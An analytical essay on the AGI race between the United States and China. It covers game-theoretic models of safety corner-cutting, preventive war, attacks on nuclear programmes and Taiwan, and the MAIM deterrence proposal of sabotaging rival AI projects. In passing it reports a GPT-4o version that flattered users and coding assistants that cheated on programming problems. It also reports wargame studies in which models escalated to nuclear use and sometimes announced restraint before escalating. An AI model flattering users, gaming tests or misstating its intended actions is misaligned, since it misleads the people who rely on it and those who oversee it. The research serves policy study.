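| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the enmity between the teams helps as much as doubling the lead, until the leader is completely safe. The bad results can occur even if neither team is reckless by temperament. One team cuts its precautions slightly to get ahead, the other responds, and they stop only when the second team would gain nothing from another cut.

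The model's surprising result is that knowing more can make everyone less safe. To show this, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, where a larger µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
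| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, a team that knows no one's capability, including its own, gains only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut in safety, and the cut adds risk to every case in which it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has a stronger reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are nearly level will cut precautions to get ahead of each other. The risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability than when they know more. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters.

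Adding teams usually increases the danger. When *e* and µ are both 1 and every team's capability is public, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Competition among American companies would therefore be a problem even if China had no interest in AGI.

The model leaves out regulation, theft from the teams and attacks on them, and it does not let teams improve their capability by investing more. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a system may have to be fairly safe to work well in the real world, as a reader pointed out in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper. The model also makes enmity equal on both sides and caps it at 1, so no team would rather have a disaster than lose. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that Washington and Beijing already fear losing more than they fear ruin, and calls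 this the "suicide region". Nobody knows how to measure Δ. A three-month lead might be enormous during an intelligence explosion and small now. The 80% figure is illustrative and cannot serve as a forecast, but the general result that close and hostile races are less safe depends much less on the exact numbers.

### When restraint pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) objects that Armstrong and colleagues do not account for the incentives behind investment in the race. Its model gives two countries a simpler choice between keeping a baseline pace and accelerating while neglecting risk. The first country to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. Each has a 50% chance of being first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both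 lose *c*, which represents the added danger of accidents, misuse and war.

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so the country benefits from accelerating if this exceeds *c*. If its rival accelerates, the country incurs *c* whatever it does, and it does better by accelerating too.

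For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16, before subtracting the cost.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both end up with 50 instead of 60 because the danger has grown and their chances of winning are still even. With a cost of 30, a country does worse by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race will still race.

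Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers, but if they don't, one optimistic government can make both race. If China rates the danger at 30 and the United States rates it at 10, the United States will accelerate whatever China does, and China, expecting this, will accelerate as well.

The size of *B* matters as much as the size of the danger. If a country can get most of AGI's benefits by adopting it second, *B* might be 80 instead of 20. Accelerating alone would then be worth only 4, and even a loss of 10 would make restraint stable. China may be in roughly this position if it mainly wants AI for its factories and hospitals.

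In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again and again, and each round has a probability *p* of ending without AGI. Until AGI arrives, they collect ordinary returns on their AI investments. Each gets *C* in a round when both keep to the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. If each country has to keep its chosen pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when:

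((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

In the example with *B* = 20 and a cost of 10, the term in square brackets equals 6. Ordinary returns from the baseline must then exceed those from accelerating alone by about 0.67 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and by 6 if it has a 50% chance. When racing is tempting, restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is a good reason to negotiate early. If the countries can react to each other, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

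In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) gets a bleaker result from a prisoner's dilemma that includes sabotage. The two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Like Abraham and colleagues, Root finds that a large enough shared danger could make cooperation worthwhile.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

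Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best case for racing as a safety measure. In *Situational Awareness*, he treats the intelligence explosion as the most dangerous period, when researchers would have to keep control of systems that were improving very quickly. A country could spend six months on safety and still finish first if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to build quickly and to guard its laboratories much better, so that China cannot catch up through theft.

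Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this argument, because a leader with a larger Δ can afford to be safer. But racing increases Δ only if the rival doesn't speed up just as much. If both countries build twice as fast, the leader may be no further ahead, and everyone has half as long to prepare. A national lead also doesn't help a company much if its closest competitor is in the same city. OpenAI could be a year ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still feel unable to pause for a month because of Anthropic.

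Brundage thinks that competition is already making companies cut corners. In 2023, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025, when he was writing, outside testers were getting days or weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain some of the change, but if they explained all of it, companies should have been fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and companies released coding assistants that still cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in written policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. These examples fit his argument, but nobody can observe how careful these companies would have been without competitors.

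Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake even if AGI gave its owner decisive power. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and finding that it is dangerous helps only if somebody can then stop development. A country committed to racing has largely given up that option. Doubling the speed of development also halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

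Supporters of racing can reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that the models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some force for technical problems. It has less force for political ones, because AI cannot do much to speed up legislation or build trust between Washington and Beijing. Even a perfectly obedient AGI could still lead to war if a rival feared how its owner would use it.

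They assign a country a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races and 0 if only its rival races. If both race, they put the payoff at 2 in the view of racing's supporters, then lower it to 1 to reflect the added danger. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. Even at 1, racing is the better response to a rival that is certain to race, so their argument depends on a country being able to influence its rival's decision. If racing guarantees that the rival races too, it yields 1. Holding back yields 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 otherwise, so it has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three. With the supporters' figure of 2, that chance would have to be above two in three. If mutual racing were likely to end in human extinction, its payoff could fall below 0, and a country would do better to hold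 back even if it knew that its rival was racing.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that the belief that motivates racing, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, also makes the race so dangerous. A rival that shares this belief may attack before it loses. A rushed system strong enough to defeat another country may escape its makers' control, and the few people who control it could end democracy at home. On this view, believing that superintelligence would be decisive is a strong reason not to race for it, and without that belief there is little need to race. The argument is weaker against a government that wants a modest lead for ordinary commercial and military reasons, as Trump's advisers mostly seem to.

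### Is the slow approach more dangerous?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long wait for AGI could be more dangerous than its arrival. In her chapter of the collection, she assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. During that time, governments would know that something powerful was coming but not how close their rivals were to building it. States tend to assume the worst under such uncertainty, and she compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the uncertain period. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to estimate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals with similar forecasts might misread each other less often.

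Kreps argues that this would require governments to see enough of one another's test results, computing power and energy use to know roughly where everyone stood. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, such knowledge leads teams to take fewer safety precautions. The two arguments are compatible because the model leaves out war and Kreps says much less about accidents. Together they suggest that rivals should begin by sharing safety methods and accident records, which could reassure the other side without showing it exactly how far behind it is.

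Events in 2026 count against part of her argument. Industry leaders declared in September that AGI had arrived, and specialists disagreed about whether they were right. If the arrival of AGI is ambiguous, reaching it sooner may not end the uncertainty. Brundage had predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His prediction now looks closer to the truth than a wait of 15 years or more, though AI must still improve a good deal in the remaining year, given GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on practical computer work.

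Kreps is probably right that secrecy makes rivals more afraid, but faster AI development does not produce openness. Companies and governments in a close race have more to hide. Her practical proposals, such as tracking computing power and auditing chips, would work at least as well if AI developed more slowly.

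## Could fear of a rival's AGI lead to war?

By 1914, Germany's generals expected that within about three years Russia's army and railways would be too strong for Germany to win a two-front war. Some thought it better to fight at once. Scholars call a war fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger a preventive war. A pre-emptive war responds to an attack that seems about to begin. A government that expected a rival's AGI to leave it defenceless might reason as those generals did. AGI could also contribute to an unplanned war if leaders in a crisis had less time to think, relied on bad advice from machines or misjudged each other's strength.

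### Why a state might prefer to fight now

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence, wrote the standard account of this reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asks why states fight when war harms both sides and both should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.8, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, whoever won. The first state therefore expects 0.7 from war and the second expects 0.1, so both would do better with any settlement that gives the first between 0.7 and 0.9.

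Fearon explains why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. They may disagree about who would win, because each has secrets and reasons to bluff. Or they may agree about the current balance of power but expect it to change, which creates a commitment problem. For example, suppose the two states divide the prize once now and once later, and a war now would settle both divisions. The first state would still win a war now with probability 0.8, but would win a war later with probability only 0.2.

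- If it fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.
- If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize now, worth 1. Later the rival could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it would leave the first state no more than 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3.

Both states would do better under a deal in which the rival concedes the whole prize now and promises 0.6 of it later. The first state would get 1.6 and the rival 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from war now. But once the rival has grown stronger, it can get at least 0.7 by fighting, and no court can hold it to its promise. The first state foresees this and attacks.

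The result depends heavily on how far the balance shifts and how much war costs.

| Later chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | 2 |

A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 is serious, but it does not justify war in this example. If the damage from war were 2, as it might be in a nuclear war, the first state would do better to keep the peace even if its rival took everything in both periods. Preventive war over AGI is therefore much harder to explain between two nuclear powers than between two countries without nuclear weapons, unless one nuclear power believes it can disarm the other or keep the fighting small.

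Uncertainty about AGI also favours peace. If the balance might shift but would otherwise stay at 0.8, then with a war cost of 0.1 the first state should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely. A government has much less evidence about a rival's AI laboratory than Germany's generals had about Russia, whose divisions and miles of railway they could count.

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, also links war to uneven growth. According to the theory, war between great powers is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order catches up with the state that leads it. The challenger's satisfaction with that order matters as much as its strength. The United States overtook Britain without a war between them, largely because it accepted the order Britain had built. Organski expected the challenger to start the war, whereas in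 Fearon's example the declining state does.

The two theories therefore disagree about when AGI would be most dangerous. In power transition theory, the danger is greatest in the years when China draws level with the United States. Under the commitment problem, it comes from any large, rapid and foreseeable shift in power, including one that makes the leader even stronger. If an American company seemed about to build superintelligence, China would be the declining state, even if its economy had been catching up for decades. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to rapid progress in AI, adds national pride as a factor. Leaders may refuse to give up any sovereignty, even when global coordination requires it, though the essay describes pride alone as unlikely to cause a war.

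### When would leaders attack an AGI programme?

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, is the fullest treatment of this question. It sets out a framework and applies it to three scenarios. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well force would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable matters because a state that already expects a war loses little by fighting it early.

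The danger of war is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead. If they also think that force could stop a rival's AGI without causing a general war, they might gamble on an attack. Slow adoption reduces the pressure to attack, because a country that is behind still has time to catch up.

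The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state that already had AGI would know much better what the technology could do, and might expect it to protect against retaliation. The country that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to risk war with a stronger enemy over a system that might not work.

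On present evidence, none of the four variables points strongly towards war. The best Chinese models are months behind the best publicly available American ones, and AI has not yet transformed either economy. An attacker could wreck a data centre, but a company can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they built the model. The two countries can destroy each other with nuclear weapons. They have lived with serious disputes since 1949 without treating war as inevitable. In May 2026 their leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told officials to set up a channel for further talks.

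An attacker would also have to decide when to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is no obvious threshold for doing so, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, however, argues that if the move to superintelligence took months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms might surprise it. That time would help a country negotiate, but it could also allow a preventive attack.

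Weisiger thinks preventive war over AGI is unlikely because building it first would bring smaller military advantages than enthusiasts claim. He makes one exception, for cases where leaders believe those claims.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes recommends that US officials rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI programme, including when and how to do it. Stokes discusses physical infiltration, cyberattack and bombing among the options for a country that has fallen behind. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he thinks that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The French site Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration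 Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* that he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) emphasised the report's most drastic option. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, threatened that China would fire missiles at the American mainland if the United States struck Chinese data centres, according to the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu does not speak for the government, but his threat shows how planning for a remote contingency can look like preparation for an attack. The report's more cautious findings are that AGI is not China's main goal in AI and that having it would not automatically bring dominance. Both weaken the case for any strike.

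### Lessons from attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, which also promised to make a rival much harder to defeat. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical analysis found that this was more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country seeking the bomb had a highly autocratic government, or when the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. States were willing to accept serious consequences if they found the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb threatening enough.

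All three conditions hold between the United States and China: their troops fought each other in Korea, China is autocratic, and the two governments disagree about much of Asia. The conditions held even more strongly in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict, but it did not attack them either.

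The attacks that did happen were against much weaker opponents, or took place in wars that had started for other reasons. Norwegian commandos and Allied bombers hit the heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was the main attack in these years that was not part of such a war. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

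The raids had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak by putting more people and money into a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. An AI programme would probably recover from an attack, as Iraq's did, because software and knowledge are easier to hide and move than a reactor. But its largest data centres would be easier to find than a secret enrichment plant because they use as much electricity as a city.

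Data centres are also easy to hit. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list naming dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. The strikes came during an existing war and had nothing to do with stopping AGI, so they fit the older pattern. They are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would start a war over a data centre, but they suggest that data centres would be among the targets in any war between the two.

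The nuclear record is an imperfect guide because no clear event marks the arrival of AGI. After August 1945, everyone understood what a bomb would do, and governments could tell a successful test from a failed one. When American industry leaders declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, China showed no sign of preparing to attack.

### What leaders believe, and how to keep them from attacking

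Karl Mueller of RAND argues, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends less on what AGI can do or how soon it comes than on what leaders believe about both. A leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is impossible. A leader who dismisses a real danger will do nothing about it.

One RAND exercise gives modest support to this view. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have required skipping the government's usual procedures. But they were giving advice in a game, and people who believe in first-mover advantages may be more hawkish to begin with.

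Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's analysis that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, even though it seems plainly better than leaving them uninformed. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington can do little to prevent overselling, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

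Mueller also points out that fear is not enough to start a war. A frightened leader still has to decide that attacking is better than waiting, and deterrence often works. He sorts the ways to influence that decision into denial, punishment and reassurance.

A country can practise denial by defending its data centres, hiding them, hardening them or spreading the work among many sites so that the work can survive the loss of any one. These measures threaten nobody, but most must be paid for in advance and may slow AI development. The attacker can also choose the weakest point, which might be a power line, a chip factory or a researcher with a grievance. Mueller adds that if an attack is cheap enough, as some cyberattacks are, a rival may try it even when it will probably fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build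 their strategy around resilience. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

Both countries can threaten to punish an attack with nuclear weapons, which probably discourages any large bombing campaign against data centres. The threat is much less useful against quiet sabotage, because nobody would believe that a country would start a nuclear war over corrupted training data. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not work either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own laboratories to destroy better ones. And a state cannot punish an attack unless it can detect it and work out who did it.

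Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war partly because their prospects without one looked so bad. The American oil embargo had left Japan to choose between retreating and running out of fuel. To keep China's leaders out of such a position, the United States could share some technology, allow more insight into its programmes, or even leave its data centres open to attack so that China need not fear what they produce. Mueller doubts this last idea would be easy to carry out, since many companies own the data centres. Promises to share AGI's benefits also face the commitment problem, so he prefers benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave.

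Some of these measures conflict. A country cannot protect its data centres from attack and also leave them vulnerable enough to reassure its rival, and the missiles it would need to retaliate frighten that rival. Tracing cyberattacks more reliably has no such drawback, which makes it one of the better investments. Hendrycks and colleagues would go much further and turn the threat of sabotage into a permanent deterrent.

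Mueller also considers the possibility that China would not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and rely on its factories to make better use of them. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy.

### Taiwan

The existing dispute over Taiwan is the one that fear about AGI could most easily worsen. China claims the island, and the United States sells it arms without promising to defend it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the chips that train American frontier models.

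Many Taiwanese have seen the chip industry as a "silicon shield", because a war would cut off a product that everyone needs, including China. American export controls weaken this protection. The less access China has to TSMC's best chips, the less it would lose if the factories stopped, while American companies would still lose a great deal. A Chinese leader who believed that AGI would soon decide the rivalry with the United States might then see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the Americans without attacking their territory. In one of RAND's eight futures, China turns to force as it falls behind.

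Seizing Taiwan's chip factories would be a poor way for China to catch up. It could not expect to capture them in working order, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. A blockade would leave American companies with the chips they already own, which are far more than Chinese companies have, but it would stop growth. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, half of the stock is less than a year old, and a blockade would prevent a laboratory from doubling its computing power as planned. TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, though most of its production is still in Taiwan.

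The United States might have its own reasons to act early. If officials thought AGI depended on Taiwanese chips, they would have more reason to commit to defending the island, and Beijing would see that commitment as a step towards Taiwanese independence. Fearon suggests that better targeting through AGI could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though he notes that those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles and that mobile launchers and submarines would make them safer.

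Mueller notes that either country might attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan, to apply pressure or weaken its economy. This seems more likely than a war that begins over AI, because it follows the pattern of the attacks on nuclear sites and does not require anyone to believe that superintelligence is close.

### How a crisis could get out of hand

Fearon's other explanation for war is that states disagree about who would win. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 by fighting. Each therefore expects 0.6 from a war and will accept no less in a settlement. These demands add up to 1.2, so no division of the prize satisfies both. At least one state is overestimating its chances, but they may find this out only by fighting.

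Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes such mistakes more likely. Satellite images can show how many aircraft and missile silos a country has, but not how good its targeting program is. Even that country may not know until it uses the program in battle. One side might also enter a confrontation without realising that enemy hackers had already broken into its systems.

Fearon argues that if both armed forces suspect that hackers are inside their networks, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, so both have a reason not to begin one. He calls this a mild force for peace, and it works only if the two sides are roughly equal in skill. He also thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side may consider attacking only because it thinks the other is about to.

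Speed adds to the risk of war. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported a false alarm. He was right, and he had a few minutes to doubt the computer. If AI-directed weapons could destroy command posts faster, or if commanders feared that they could, governments might want to shorten or remove that delay.

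The Soviet Union came close to removing human control over nuclear launches with a system called Dead Hand, designed to help retaliate if the country's leaders were dead. Several governments have since given assurances that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to it, because automation may appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses less concern about the machines, but no less about the people who command them.

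The more common danger is probably that an official who still makes the decision follows bad advice from AI. The official may rely on software to summarise intelligence, estimate the enemy's plans and list the options, and in a hurry may accept its recommendation. Rendall and colleagues point out that an adversary could manipulate such a system and that it might repeat biases in its training data. They also accept that AI could help by correcting human misperceptions. Mueller reads the historical evidence as strongly against accidental wars, because somebody nearly always decides to fight. On his view, bad advice is dangerous mainly because it can persuade a leader to make that decision.

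### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested what such advice might look like by having language models play governments in simulated crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each lead an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The games began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested tended to escalate, even from the neutral start, and often built up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training launched most of them and explained one with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

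That study had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models simulating the same teams broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference to what the models did. A government that used such a model to predict a particular foreign leader's actions would therefore learn little about that leader.

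In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents that made an action more violent than the model intended.

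At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a small one to complete surrender. The models' reasoning dealt at length with credibility and deception, and they sometimes announced restraint before escalating. Nuclear threats more often provoked the opponent than made it back down.

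These results show that models with ordinary safety training will use nuclear weapons in a game, which some people had assumed they would refuse to do. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and companies have since replaced all three. The rules rewarded winning territory, and the players had no families, parties or allies to consider. The models may have treated the exercise as fiction. Payne had no human players to compare them with, so the games cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. No government is known to be planning to let a chatbot decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

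The effect of deadlines matters more for the use of AI as an adviser. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit and lost all of them, but when it faced a deadline, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of its games. A ministry that tested such a model only without deadlines would conclude that it was restrained, and might not discover that it escalates under time pressure until a real ultimatum was about to expire.

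## Can states deter one another from seeking AI dominance?

If a government fears a rival's AI project, it might be able to sabotage the project without starting a war. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a system of deterrence based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that might give it dominance, so it would have less reason to start one. The other two parts of their strategy are non-proliferation and the use of AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, which they call competitiveness.

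### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case it might destroy them all. They expect threatened states to act before a rival builds one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and consider it the default regime because states can already spy on large AI projects and disrupt them. They deny that they are urging anyone to attack.

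A threatened state would escalate in steps, each giving its rival a chance to back down. It would begin with espionage, to learn which projects matter and where they are weak. It could then turn to covert sabotage. A blackmailed employee might tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If this failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. The next step would be physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary, and the last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

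Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep states from escalating by mistake. Governments would tell one another which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and use inspections to confirm which projects were ordinary. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects so much that nobody could sabotage them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences.

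It is hard to tell whether the proposal is a prediction or a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In a reply beneath their article, a defender conceded that the proposal could have been clearer and argued that it is both. According to the defender, states can already cripple each other's largest AI projects and should preserve that ability as the technology changes.

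### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) likens MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might bring dominance |
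| Purpose of the response | To punish the attacker | To stop or delay the project |
| Visibility of the trigger | Sensors can usually see missiles coming | Much of the progress happens inside computers |
| Chance that the response works | Very high, if the weapons survive | Unknown |
| What must survive | Each side's means of retaliation | Each side's means of sabotage |
| How long it must last | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states can verify restraint |

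Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear trigger, a known attacker and a retaliatory strike that will almost certainly succeed. They find that MAIM lacks some of these features and that it is doubtful whether it has the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on prevention, so it should not be judged by the standards of retaliation. They argue that the victim does not need to know who attacked, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state from pursuing a project regardless of who the saboteur would be.

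That is true of the loss, but it is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. Low-level sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far only if the rival knows who is warning it and about what, and a company that finds a corrupted training run may blame its own engineers.

Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first part of the system. A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why this matters. A state considering a nuclear first strike gains *V* if it disarms its enemy, which happens with probability π, and suffers damage *D* if it does not. Mounting the strike costs *I*. It breaks even when:

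π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

The strike is therefore worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, the prize must be worth more than about 122 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, but more than 9,100 if it has a 10% chance. A secure retaliatory force makes π very small, so both sides can safely wait.

The model assumes that waiting offers no such safety in a race to AGI. If the winner controls its AGI, it dominates the other state completely, and if it loses control, the other state suffers the disaster too. MAIM is meant to supply the missing deterrent by penalizing a state before it reaches AGI, which works only if the other state notices in time.

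The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concludes that the analogy can help even where the technologies differ, partly by showing which policies will not transfer.

### A line that both sides can see

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the main red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague a line to deter anyone.

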